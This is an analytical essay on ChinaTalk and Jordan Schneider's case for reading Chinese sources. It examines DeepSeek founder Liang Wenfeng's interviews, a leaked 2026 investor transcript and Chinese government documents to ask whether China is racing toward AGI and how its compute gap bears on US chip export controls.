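# ChinaTalk and Jordan Schneider: reading Chinese AI sources and supporting export controls

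## What ChinaTalk is and why Schneider argues for reading Chinese sources

ChinaTalk is an English-language newsletter and podcast about China, technology and US-China relations. Jordan Schneider started it around 2017 as a side project in a Peking University dormitory while he was a graduate student, and he still runs it. He and his staff translate and interpret statements by Chinese AI founders, officials and state media, including a July 2024 interview with Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek. They also take positions on American policy and support limits on selling advanced AI chips to China.

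Much of this work is public-source research, which means learning about a government or an industry from documents that anyone can obtain. (People in the field usually call it "open source research", but it is unrelated to open-source software.) The policy writing mostly concerns export controls, the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips, chipmaking tools and related technology to China. These rules target compute, which is the computing power that companies use to build AI models (training) and run them to produce answers (inference). Most of it comes from specialised chips.

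### Schneider and his publication

Schneider has a history degree from Yale and a master's in economics from Peking University's Yenching Academy, according to *Jordan Schneider*, a short biography from UNAM, Mexico's national university. He worked at Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy; Bridgewater, a hedge fund; and Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. He then became a senior analyst at Rhodium Group, a research firm known for its work on the Chinese economy, and a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

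For roughly its first five years, ChinaTalk was a sideline to these jobs. In November 2021 the newsletter went out free to 8,000 people. ChinaTalk's *2021 Year in Review* (2021) reported about 10,000 downloads per podcast episode and flat listenership over the year. At the time, Schneider had one part-time editor and paid outside writers $100 or more a column. He had left full-time think tank work by 2023. In a grant application from that year, ChinaTalk's *Support for deep coverage of China and AI*, he reported 26,000 subscribers and a budget of $35,000 a year for the previous two years.

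ChinaTalk then grew quickly. ChinaTalk (2025) claimed 50,000 subscribers early that year and announced its first two full-time employees. By December it had 65,000 subscribers, which ChinaTalk's *Our Year in Review* (2025) described as a 60% rise, and it passed 75,000 in mid-2026, according to ChinaTalk's *The 20 Most Interesting Ideas We've Found in 2026* (2026). These are the publisher's own figures and they don't quite fit together, since a 60% rise to 65,000 implies a start near 41,000, not 50,000. The growth is still clear enough, and most of it came from the newsletter. The podcast drew 10,000 to 15,000 listeners an episode in 2025, not many more than four years earlier.

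Schneider is no longer ChinaTalk's only writer, so it matters who wrote each piece. The analysts he named at the end of 2025 were Lily Ottinger, Irene Zhang, Nick Corvino and Aqib Zakaria, and guests also write columns.

### Who pays for it

Before 2023, ChinaTalk's income came from subscribers and the occasional advertiser. It then received grants through Manifund, a charity that gives chosen individuals, called regrantors, a budget to hand out. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) lists $38,000 for ChinaTalk from two regrantors, Joel Becker and Evan Hubinger, between September 2023 and August 2024. Manifund calls this ChinaTalk's first outside funding, although Schneider had mentioned holding an Emergent Ventures fellowship in 2021. The money let Schneider cut back on the consulting that supported him. In early 2025, ChinaTalk thanked its advertisers and named four donors: Emergent Ventures,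 Schmidt Futures, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Hubinger. In its 2026 account, Manifund also lists Macroscopic and Coefficient Giving, and reports five full-time staff.

Most of these donors have a stake in AI policy. Hubinger has worked as a safety researcher at Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI labs and has publicly backed chip controls. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund exists to fund work on AI risk. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety research, and Macroscopic has funded Eleos AI, a group that studies whether AI systems could be conscious. Schmidt Futures is the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who invests in AI and chaired a US commission on AI and national security. Emergent Ventures, a grant programme at the Mercatus Center in Virginia, is the exception because it backs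 individuals across many fields and has no obvious AI agenda.

ChinaTalk's funding doesn't show that donors chose its positions. Schneider was already publishing on chip controls in October 2022, nearly a year before the Manifund money. He also wrote at the end of 2025 that ChinaTalk accepts only unrestricted funding, and that this had held back hiring. ChinaTalk seems to apply this rule flexibly. Tarbell, which funds journalism about AI, gave a grant for a 2026 article on AI in Chinese schools, and in *What is ChinaTalk?* Schneider offered advertisers sponsored content and paid interviews.

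Becker explained his donation in a comment under Schneider's application. He wrote that funders in effective altruism, the charity movement behind much AI safety giving, were scared of anything resembling an AI race. He thought the fear was misplaced here because he saw Schneider as pushing for a more transparent information environment and "not for racing".

### The argument for reading Party documents

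Schneider made his case for public-source research most directly in the last weeks of 2021. In *How to Grok the CCP*, he interviewed Manoj Kewalramani, head of China research at the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bangalore. Play Podcasts' *ChinaTalk* episode listing dates the audio version to 16 November 2021. Kewalramani was writing 2,000 words or more a day about the People's Daily, the newspaper of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). He began by following its pandemic coverage for a book, and by the spring of 2020 he was reading it every morning. It took him two and a half to three and a half hours.

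He read it for a record of what the top leaders were doing and saying, a sense of their political and economic priorities, and the ideological line from which policy would later follow. In 2021, for instance, he noticed more and more references to "redness" and red heritage, alongside a Party campaign to study its own history. He did not read it for news, since a flood or an explosion that would lead any other country's papers might go unmentioned on the front page, while the editors ran a picture of snow or of Xi Jinping. He also did not expect to find the details of social or economic policy there. He told Schneider that the paper shows what the leadership thinks, but only "as much as they would like you to".

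One of his examples shows that the text alone can support more than one reading. Earlier in 2021 the paper had carried talk of presenting a "lovable" China, and a long commentary praising Zhou Enlai, the premier whose diplomacy in the 1950s won China more friends abroad. Kewalramani first wondered whether somebody was telling Xi to drop the abrasive style that journalists call Wolf Warrior diplomacy. On reflection he thought it more likely that the writers wanted more attention to the developing world, and he thought later propaganda and policy supported this.

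Schneider complained that hardly anyone writing in English does this work. He told Kewalramani that knowing Chinese isn't enough, because official documents have their own vocabulary. Tanner Greer, an essayist and repeat ChinaTalk guest, gave an example a year later in Palladium's *Why We Need the Center for Strategic Translation*. At each five-yearly Party Congress from 2002 to 2017, the Party's leader reported that China was in a "period of important strategic opportunity". In October 2022 Xi said instead that China had entered a period in which "strategic opportunities, risks, and challenges are concurrent". Greer took the new wording, which a newcomer would read as filler, to mean that the leadership no longer planned around a peaceful world and easy gains from globalisation. He added that its full meaning would emerge only as lower officials used the phrase.

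Greer also explained why such phrases carry information. The leadership has to steer some 96 million Party members, and it does so by condensing its plans and judgments into slogans that it repeats in speeches, directives and daily propaganda. It can't hide the slogans from foreigners without hiding them from its own officials. This seems to me the best reason to expect to learn something from documents that outsiders often dismiss as propaganda.

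Almost nobody teaches the skill. Schneider said a student can take a degree in political science or even China studies without finding a 12-week course in it. In his year-end essay, he guessed that perhaps two dozen academics and analysts outside the intelligence agencies had learned it and used it in English-language public debate, and he wanted a few hundred. Nearly all of those he had spoken to were self-taught. His model was Donald Kagan's seminar. Kagan, his ancient history professor at Yale, taught students to look for the author's agenda in every source, including Thucydides.

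Nobody much pays for it either. Journalists with five articles a week to file have no time for long Party texts, and many of the people who do read them fit it in before or after another job. Schneider and Pradyumna Prasad, in *War Between the US and China*, a 2022 essay aimed at philanthropists, went through the possible funders one at a time:

- Intelligence agencies employ China analysts but rotate them between subjects and want quick answers.
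- Universities give little credit for policy work.
- Companies and foreign governments fund think tanks a year at a time, usually in sums under $250,000, and have interests of their own.
- Newsletter readers are largely officials paying out of their own pockets. As far as Schneider knew, only Bill Bishop's *Sinocism* earned enough to support one full-time job.

The essay estimated that about 700 people in the United States research China outside government, though Schneider warned that the count could be off by a factor of two. By comparison, the Federal Reserve alone employs more than 400 economists with doctorates.

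ChinaTalk's finances support his claim. In November 2021, fewer than 80 of its 8,000 readers were paying, and advertising brought in about $100 an episode. Schneider was then seeking funding for an online course in reading the CCP. In 2023 he still wanted to create the course, though he had a monthly reading club in which about fifty analysts discussed Party documents. The donors who eventually paid for full-time staff came largely from AI safety, and his pitch to Manifund had been about China and AI.

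The most consequential part of Schneider's argument concerns bias. Many people in the China debate assume the worst of the CCP, and of Xi in particular, and Schneider allowed that they may sometimes be right. But someone who already sees every move as a bid for world power, and has no other source that could contradict this, will interpret each new event the same way. Schneider called that a circle of confirmation bias, "dangerous if you're actually wrong". He was not claiming that China is benign. A hawk could read the documents closely and remain a hawk, but would at least have tested that view against the evidence.

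Schneider's own essay needed a correction of this kind. An early version of its summary put the chance of a US-China war by 2050 at 50%, citing the forecasting site Metaculus. A reader pointed out that the forecast covered war between any two of the world's ten biggest military spenders, and estimated the chance of a serious US-China war at closer to 10 to 20%. Schneider blamed a last-minute edit and changed the text.

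A longtime CIA China analyst, whose comments Schneider posted under the essay, supported more public research as a good and very cheap investment but did not think lack of understanding contributed much to the risk of war. In the analyst's view, material factors, institutional self-interest and emotionally based ideological leanings drive policy, and fact-finding rarely changes them. If that is right, better reading of Chinese sources will improve analysis but may not change decisions. Schneider and Prasad had themselves called the link from research to lower risk the most challenging part of their case.

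### How Kewalramani reads

Schneider asked Kewalramani to design the missing course. His answer amounts to a reading order, from the institutions down to results on the ground:

1. Learn which Party and state bodies exist, which posts matter and who does what. A reader should know, for example, how the Ministry of State Security, the Ministry of Public Security and the Cyberspace Administration differ, and how they deal with one another.
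2. Rank the publications. The People's Daily, the Economic Daily and the Security Times cover different ground and carry different authority.
3. Start with speeches by the top leaders, and with the readouts (official summaries) of meetings and study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body of about two dozen people. These set the frame for policy.
4. Go on to the guidelines and opinions that the Central Committee issues jointly with the State Council, China's cabinet. They are long, abstract and repetitive, but they follow a fixed pattern: a preamble, a "guiding ideology", principles, targets for years such as 2025 or 2035, and a pathway for reaching them.
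5. Turn to laws, regulations and ministry rules for the specifics. A central guideline might call for using AI to supervise progress on carbon targets and leave open how anyone is to do it.
6. Compare. Take a central guideline, see how each ministry interpreted it, and then find out what happened.

The ranking keeps a reader from treating an excited newspaper commentary as a Politburo decision. The comparison at the end is more important, because ministries sometimes interpret the same guideline very differently and local interests distort it further. Kewalramani wanted students to draw this as a flow chart, from the original wording to the outcome. A quotation from a central document, however senior its source, is evidence of what the leadership wants officials to do, but showing that they did it takes separate evidence.

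Schneider said his Chinese left much to be desired and that he used machine translation to get the gist. He thought the ability to read these documents was less scarce than the combination of that ability and a feel for elite politics or bureaucracy, since people with one often lack the other.

Kewalramani also warned that anyone who reads only official readouts and the People's Daily misses the diversity of thought in China and comes to believe in a unified opinion that doesn't exist. Chinese scholars have real debates, in forums that foreigners could often reach but seldom try to. This complicates Schneider's remedy for confirmation bias. Someone who suspects that China acts with a single will and checks Party documents will find much that seems to confirm it. Testing that suspicion also requires reading people who don't have to repeat the Party line, such as the Chinese economists whose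 debates over industrial policy ChinaTalk had published earlier that year.

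## What Chinese AI founders say: Liang Wenfeng and his peers

Company founders don't have to write in the Party's vocabulary, so they can offer readers something other than the official line. But they still have to satisfy investors, hire researchers and stay on good terms with officials. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, seldom speaks in public, and ChinaTalk's readings of him rest mostly on a magazine interview from July 2024 and the record of an investor meeting that leaked two years later.

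### The Waves interview

Waves, a business publication from the Chinese tech news company 36Kr, ran the interview on 17 July 2024. It was Lily Yu's (于丽丽) second interview with Liang. She had interviewed him in May 2023 for *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), just after his hedge fund, High-Flyer, set up DeepSeek.

The annotated English version, ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, came out in late 2024. By then DeepSeek had previewed its reasoning model R1, but the full model drew world attention only in January 2025. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues later wrote in *DeepSeek* (2025) that even China's AI community had rarely mentioned the company before December 2024. ChinaTalk's readers therefore had a long statement from Liang in English before most people had heard of him. The research firm SemiAnalysis and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had noticed DeepSeek before ChinaTalk did. Both praised its work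 in May 2024, and Yu quoted them.

The translators left some Chinese phrases beside the English, such as 弯路 for the "detours" that DeepSeek learns from, so a reader with some Chinese can check them. They also added notes in brackets, and at least one looks wrong. When Yu told Liang that people called DeepSeek the industry's catfish, he replied that it had become one by accident. In their note, ChinaTalk's translators suggest an allusion to a Wong Kar-wai television drama. Cosmia Nebula, who independently translated both of Yu's interviews, links instead to the "catfish effect", a common business idiom about a predator that keeps the other fish in the tank lively, which fits a question about a price war much better. ChinaTalk also credits one question to "An Yong", which is only the magazine's Chinese name, but neither slip changes the substance of the interview.

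Schneider inserted a comment where Liang describes the origin of multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's method for reducing a model's memory use. A young researcher had the idea, and a team then spent months getting it to work. This reminded Schneider of Alec Radford, who made early contributions to OpenAI's GPT models. He argued that, unlike in chip manufacturing, a sharp and hungry person in their twenties can advance AI algorithms without a PhD and years in industry, and that China has many such people. He based this on a handful of anecdotes, though it is consistent with Liang's account of his own hiring.

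Liang said that DeepSeek's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean merely "general-purpose AI", but the Chinese text of the interview uses the English letters. Liang thought AGI might take two, five or ten years, and admitted that his staff disagreed about how to reach it. This goal was his reason for designing new model architectures when most Chinese companies copied Meta's Llama model and built applications on it. He said the real gap between China and the United States was between imitation and originality, rather than the year or two that people often cite.

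He also ruled out moving away from open source, which here means publishing a model's trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run it (also called open-weight). He argued that secrecy protects a company only for a while, that a team that knows how to innovate protects it for longer, and that publishing helps attract such a team. He said that nobody who worked on the V2 model had come back from overseas, and that the team consisted of new graduates, PhD students in their fourth or fifth year, and people a few years out of university.

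Kevin Xu, an investor who used to work at GitHub, told Schneider in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, a podcast from early 2025, that all of Liang's rare interviews contain a recruiting pitch, because he competes for staff with companies that can probably pay more. Schneider noticed that Liang had talked about benefits to humanity in 2023, but in 2024 talked more about showing that Chinese engineers could do "hardcore innovation". Xu also warned against treating DeepSeek as typical of China or as part of a national AI strategy, since a hedge fund paid for it and it had no pressure to make money. Liang's interviews are therefore good evidence of his aims for DeepSeek but reveal little about what Beijing wanted.

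### The fourfold gap

One passage of the interview later turned up in the American debate over export controls. Yu had asked why Llama's architecture lagged the world's best. Liang estimated that China's best work might trail the best abroad by a factor of two in model structure and training dynamics (roughly, how well a model learns during training). Chinese developers would then need twice the compute for the same result. He thought there might be another factor of two in data efficiency, which would mean twice the training data and twice the compute to process it. Together:

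2 (structure and training) × 2 (data efficiency) = 4 times the compute for the same result

In January 2025 ChinaTalk ran a guest post by AI policy researchers Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang, who wrote that DeepSeek's leadership had "openly acknowledged a 4x compute disadvantage". They cited this to support the claim that DeepSeek's main constraint was the compute gap between the US and China, which export controls had widened. They then quoted Liang's answer from "this means we need twice the computing power" onward, leaving out the earlier part where he names the cause.

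ChinaTalk's translation matches the Chinese text from 暗涌 (the magazine's Chinese name). Liang compares the best level in China with the best abroad and qualifies both gaps with 可能 ("possibly"). ChinaTalk kept the comparison and both hedges. The meaning shifted only when Heim and Huang quoted the translation.

What a lab can achieve depends, roughly, on two things multiplied together:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency

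Liang's fourfold gap is about efficiency. Suppose a Chinese lab and an American lab have 10,000 identical chips each. On his estimate, the Chinese lab gets only as much from its chips as the American lab would get from 2,500. The result would be the same if the labs were equally efficient and the Chinese lab had only 2,500 chips, so the two situations are easy to confuse. But the lab in the first case needs better algorithms, while the lab in the second needs more chips. A lab with both problems would get a sixteenth of what the American lab gets from its 10,000 chips.

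An export ban reduces the number of chips. It can lower efficiency only indirectly, by limiting the trial and error on large numbers of chips that Heim and Huang say is needed to find efficient methods. That's plausible, but Liang's estimate doesn't measure this effect. He presented the gap as one that DeepSeek's research was steadily closing, and by Heim and Huang's own dating, serious chip restrictions had begun only nine months before the interview. Schneider added a bracketed comment elsewhere in their post but none here, although his site had already published the full passage.

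The next remark Heim and Huang quoted was better evidence. Yu had asked about fundraising, and Liang replied that he had no plans for it in the short term. In ChinaTalk's translation, he added that money had never been the problem and "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Heim and Huang translated the last part as "it's the embargo on high-end chips". The Chinese wording, 高端芯片被禁运, supports both translations, and here Liang does name chip restrictions as his constraint.

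The half about money deserves more suspicion. In 2023 Liang had told Yu that he was talking to possible funders, and that venture capitalists wanted to cash out too soon to back research. According to Xu, Liang tried to raise venture capital and couldn't, which would give him an obvious reason to say that he never needed it.

### The leaked minutes

On 23 July 2026 a record of a meeting between Liang and investors leaked online, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026). People call it the minutes, but the version from Gelonghui, a Chinese investment site, is close to a full transcript. According to a note at the top, neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it.

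The evidence that the leaked text is genuine is circumstantial but fairly good. In June, before the leak, the South China Morning Post reported that Liang had repeatedly told investors of his commitment to AGI at an online meeting in May. ChainCatcher had also described a four-hour meeting in mid-May at which one corporate investor spent ten minutes introducing himself and asking three lengthy questions. The leaked text contains a speech much like this investor's. Liang also says in the text that DeepSeek's last release was at the end of April and the next will be at the end of June, which fits a meeting in May.

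A forger could have read those reports. Fortune (2026) carried a Bloomberg story whose reporters had not verified the transcript, but their sources said DeepSeek had paused a second funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments. 新浪科技's *交流会纪要外泄影响DeepSeek融资？* (2026), a report from the news site Sina Tech, cited a DeepSeek insider who called talk of such a pause not credible, and noted that the company had made no official response. Lin (林), however, in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出* (2026), a report for a Hangzhou city newspaper, attributed the words to Liang without caveat and placed the meeting during the second funding round.

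Even if the record is genuine, its exact wording is doubtful. It has "Office" where Anthropic's model Opus would make sense, which looks like a speech-recognition error. Points that Liang makes repeatedly over the four hours are safer to rely on than any single phrase.

In August, ChinaTalk's staff argued in *The DeepSeek Thesis* that learning is the core of Liang's plan for AGI, and the transcript supports them. Liang says that current models already outdo people when given complete context and instructions, but that nobody can provide these in practice. A new employee spends two months getting to know a company, after which a manager can ask for a colleague by name without explaining who he is. A model that kept learning could get to know the company in the same way. Liang expects such models to come after chain-of-thought reasoning and agents, followed by models that develop their own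 successors, and finally robots. He concedes that nobody has yet found a method of continual learning that works.

ChinaTalk also reported that business customers are DeepSeek's largest source of revenue and might bring in hundreds of millions of dollars this year. According to the transcript, that depends on demand continuing to grow and DeepSeek finding more chips to buy. Liang sees products as by-products of the work on AGI, and says that at one point the company didn't want to maintain its consumer service.

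Liang says Huawei allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, about a tenth of what the big internet companies received. He counts four of them as equal to one of Nvidia's current chips and says he bought them mainly to help Huawei build up its software. He adds that the internet companies need them more because DeepSeek can buy some "noncompliant chips" (不合规的卡). ChinaTalk called this remark revealing. It suggests a supply outside approved channels, but Liang doesn't give the model, quantity or seller, or say whether the chips break American or Chinese rules.

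His total is also hard to verify. He says DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, while the introduction to ChinaTalk's Waves translation had cited an outside guess of more than 50,000. Liang was explaining to investors why he wanted to spend their money on chips, so he had a reason to stress how few DeepSeek had.

ChinaTalk's staff also noticed that the dangers of AGI never come up in the transcript. The biggest risk Liang names is losing his staff. The omission is weak evidence of what he privately thinks, since no investor asked about them.

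A single quotation from the meeting can mislead, because Liang's emphasis changes with his argument. He says that DeepSeek lacks neither money nor resources when he is arguing that keeping the team together is all that matters, but he says that resources are the only gap when he explains why it trails the Americans. *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Zhang's report for the business news service Yicai, led with the gap. Liang blames it partly on chips that Chinese companies can't buy and partly on lower investment than in the United States, so he also treats money as part of the problem.

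He describes DeepSeek as a year or more behind the leading American companies while using about a twentieth of their compute. Unlike the fourfold estimate of 2024, this is a claim about the amount of compute, the kind of evidence Heim and Huang needed. It doesn't make DeepSeek twenty times as efficient, because a lab that reaches a given level a year late can use methods that need less compute and have appeared in the meantime.

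The biggest change since 2024 is that DeepSeek, which had no financing plans then, now has outside investors. Its first round, which closed in late May or June 2026, raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself, and the other investors included Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. Liang tells the meeting that the round reduced the risk of losing staff, because they received valuable share options. He has so far kept his promise to stay open. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek has openly released every model since R1.

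ChinaTalk quoted Liang as saying that the government "won't give [them] a cent" if DeepSeek fails, and read this as reassuring investors that he would manage their money soundly. In the transcript, he is explaining why DeepSeek, unlike Bell Labs, has to support itself financially, and he doesn't mention failure. On either reading, he can't speak for Beijing, and a national fund had just bought a stake in the company.

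### AGI-Next

On 10 January 2026, several of Liang's competitors assessed their own position at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing hosted by Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu. DeepSeek did not attend. A Chinese tech commentator posted a 40-page transcript, and ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translated about half of it.

Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, told the audience that the gap with the United States might still be widening. He said that Chinese labs were doing well in open models and felt good about it, but that most American models are closed. The moderator, Li Guangmi, then asked the panel how likely a Chinese team was to be the world's leading AI company in three to five years.

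Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who had worked at OpenAI, thought the probability "quite high" but gave no number. He wondered whether China could make its own lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, and whether Chinese business customers would pay enough for AI. He was more concerned that too few Chinese researchers take on problems that nobody has shown to be solvable.

Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the odds at 20% and called even that very optimistic. He estimated that the United States has 10 to 100 times as much compute as China. He said American labs put a great deal of their compute into next-generation research, while his own team used most of its compute just to meet delivery commitments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) offers some support for his account, reporting that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute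 in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, combined. Yang Qiang, an academic on the panel, and Tang were hopeful but gave no odds.

Lin's answer is more persuasive because it was unwelcome. He called the question dangerous because a speaker at such an event isn't supposed to pour cold water on everything. But pessimism could also strengthen the case for more support. Li closed the panel by calling for more capital and compute for China's AGI industry, and Tang suggested that the government could help by giving researchers like Lin more time for innovation.

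## What Party and government documents say about AI

DeepSeek's founder wants AGI, but neither he nor his competitors can commit the Chinese government to pursuing it. American officials and executives often assume that the Chinese government wants it too. In spring 2025, when Interior Secretary Doug Burgum was warning of an "AI arms race" and others were calling for a Manhattan Project, ChinaTalk published a staged debate on whether China is racing to develop AGI. An anonymous contributor wrote the parts of both a Believer who thinks China is racing to beat the United States and a Skeptic who doubts it.

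The contributor counts policymakers as believers in AGI only if they expect AI to surpass people in essentially every kind of thinking within years, not decades, and think this justifies investing on a large scale. The Believer cites the State Council's 2017 goal of making China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. The Skeptic replies that Beijing then wanted facial recognition, self-driving cars and industrial automation. Its much-promoted AI "megaproject" spent only $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects.

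### One term with two meanings

The main textual problem is an ambiguous phrase from spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In a meeting readout, the Politburo stressed the development of tongyong rengong zhineng (通用人工智能), a term China's top leaders had never used before. It is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean just "general-purpose AI".

The Believer argues that everyone in AI was talking about AGI that spring, so the leaders must at least have discussed human-level AI before putting the term in such an important document. The Skeptic looks at how others in the system explained and used the term afterwards. Party media usually follow a big announcement with clarifications, and a couple of months later a People's Daily op-ed referred to the meeting and contrasted specialised AI with general-purpose AI. Its author used "general-purpose" to mean systems that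 can do several tasks, and described them as still in their early stages.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then made the term a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. By 2025, the projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. American companies were building clusters about a hundred times as large.

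The Skeptic is following the method Kewalramani recommended, which is to start with a phrase from the central leadership and then look at how ministries interpret it. The op-ed is weaker evidence than the GPU figure, because its author may not have known what the Politburo discussed, and in 2023 a firm believer in human-level AI could also have said that the technology was at an early stage. Officials who expected AGI soon and wanted to build it would hardly have planned on 1,024 chips. But that figure comes from one programme and shows how one ministry understood the instruction, which may differ from what the Politburo meant.

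The English abbreviation "AGI", which Liang used in his Waves interview, isn't always clearer. *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian's guest article for ChinaTalk, examines "Way to AGI", a Chinese wiki that enthusiasts started in April 2023 and that has since drawn more than 2 million visitors. Only two of its hundreds of documents dealt with AGI as a concept, and the same person wrote both. Much of the rest taught beginners to build simple chatbots and make money from them. Qian advises anyone asking whether China takes AGI seriously to decide first what they mean by "AGI" and whom they mean by "China".

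### The evidence for a race

Most of the Believer's best evidence dates from early 2025. In February, Gao Wen wrote in the People's Daily that AI was moving from "weak AI to strong AI", and called it a commanding height in competition between great powers. Gao heads Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and had briefed the Politburo on AI in 2018. He had also co-written a 2021 paper on the security risks of AGI, so by "strong AI" he probably meant more than a versatile chatbot. The Skeptic never really answers this point and turns to the ministry's 1,024 GPUs. A better answer would be that Gao is a scientist who runs a large laboratory, and that an article under his name doesn't commit the leadership.

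Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong had also announced AGI programmes that pooled computing power and data, and officials there were discussing approaches beyond today's language models. The Skeptic concedes that these were the first policies aimed specifically at general-purpose AI, but points out that their details covered healthcare, government services, city management and self-driving cars.

Liang met Premier Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of DeepSeek's rise. The Skeptic reads these meetings as a signal that the government's crackdown on tech companies was over. But hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats at Xi's meeting, and attention from top leaders guarantees little, since Li Keqiang, then premier, courted Alibaba's founder Jack Ma in 2013, years before regulators cracked down on the company. Li Qiang and Liang reportedly discussed the government's annual work report.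 The finished report promoted the wide application of large models and the "AI+" initiative, which had also been in the previous year's report.

The largest sum in the debate is the Bank of China's plan, announced in January 2025, to put 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) into AI over five years. Every major ministry sent someone to the launch. The Skeptic compares the annual amounts:

- Bank of China: $140 billion ÷ 5 = $28 billion a year
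- Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project: an intended $100 billion a year

Both figures are promises, so the comparison is rough. More importantly, the bank's money was also meant for robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and air taxis. The Believer answers that the bank's chairman named computing centres as a priority, but neither side knows how much of the money the centres would get.

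The contributor judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government. There was no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, and there was no centralised project to build it. Several founders, including Liang and Moonshot AI's Yang Zhilin, did seek AGI, so asking whether "China" is racing treats a divided country as one actor. The verdict covered China's aims but not its ability to achieve them. The contributor would reconsider if the government or major investors began radically centralising resources and changed their public tone.

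The verdict on government seems right to me for the documents available at the time, although this test could miss a secret programme, since its planners would have every reason to keep their public tone the same. Published texts are good evidence of priorities and of the language that officials may use. Once the Politburo has used a term, a ministry or a province can attach it to a programme and ask for money, whatever the programme contains. The texts offer hints at best about classified work. Zhang found one in an October 2025 guide from the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, which told officials to keep secrets out of AI models not cleared to handle them. She inferred that cleared models exist, but the wording doesn't show how capable they are.

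### The 2025 study session and AI Plus

On 25 April 2025, soon after the debate appeared, the Politburo held a study session on AI. Another unsigned ChinaTalk article explained how these sessions work. They last about two hours, most of which goes to a lecture by an expert whom Party staff have chosen and coached. One professor said his lecture took more than three months to prepare. The sessions are mainly meant to settle and broadcast the leader's view of a subject, but action sometimes follows. A 2023 session on military governance came a few months before a purge of generals. Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025) noted that no other science or technology topic had received two sessions.

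The article compared the readout with the one from 2018 and found that an orientation towards applications had moved into the title. In CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, it comes directly after self-reliance. Xi did not particularly emphasise AGI, but he invoked China's "whole of nation" system and wanted comprehensive planning of computing resources. This comes close to the change of tone that readers of the debate had been told to watch for. However, he tied the phrase to self-reliance in core technologies, and the goals he listed were broad.

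ChinaTalk's contributor called the session "a continuation of ambiguity" on AGI, which is fair. The contributor also claimed that the focus on applications "falsifies" the idea of a single technological goal. That goes too far, because Xi may have left such a goal out of his closing remarks, or the editors may have left it out of their summary.

In August 2025 the State Council issued its opinions on the AI+ initiative, usually called the AI Plus plan. According to a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer, the plan's goal is for China to enter a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035. That goal is about how widely people use AI, which supports the Skeptic. The plan also calls for better basic models, more computing power, more data and more trained people, all of which a country seeking AGI would need too. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing organisation Concordia AI and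 advises Chinese government bodies on AI safety, has described an emphasis on use outside government, too. According to a summary by the host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Tse sees the Chinese AI community as less concerned with AGI timelines than with practical applications.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi gave his fullest public statement on AI on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he said China must encourage open source. Moonshot had released Kimi K3, a model close to the American frontier, a day or so earlier. Schneider discussed the speech with staff writers Irene Zhang, Aqib Zakaria and Lily Ottinger in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*. He took it at first as a strong declaration in favour of openness, but it also reminded him of Xi's 2017 Davos speech, which presented China as open for business. Within weeks of Davos, Beijing was putting economic pressure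 on South Korea over an American missile-defence system, and disputes with Japan, Australia and India followed. Schneider advised anyone who had never read another Xi speech to be wary of this one.

Schneider and Zakaria thought that Beijing sees AI as a "normal technology". If AI is one more product, it makes sense to sell it cheaply around the world, as China has done with its other exports, and to wait for Chinese chips instead of depending on American ones. This view also explains how Xi could call for openness and security in the same speech, which Americans tend to see as a contradiction. Zakaria compared AI, as China sees it, to the internet, which a government can spread as widely as possible while insisting on good cybersecurity. Schneider added that this view might be right or "three months away from being spectacularly wrong", and that he expected the government to change course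 if a model frightened it.

Ottinger, Zakaria and Zhang disagreed about whom Xi's line on open source was for. Ottinger had visited Chinese labs and met researchers who love open source and worry about a crackdown like the one on Jack Ma. She thought Xi was reassuring them. Zakaria suspected that some companies wanted to close their models and that Xi was warning them not to. Zhang sided mostly with Ottinger and doubted that Xi had said anything against closed models.

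Others gave less weight to Xi's line on open source. On Sinica's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026), a podcast recorded in Beijing just after the conference, host Kaiser Kuo pointed out that it was a single line. He cited the China analyst Matt Sheehan, who considered it a restatement of existing policy. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) noted that Xi's next point was about risk, security and control, and concluded that Beijing hadn't yet decided how to balance these with open source.

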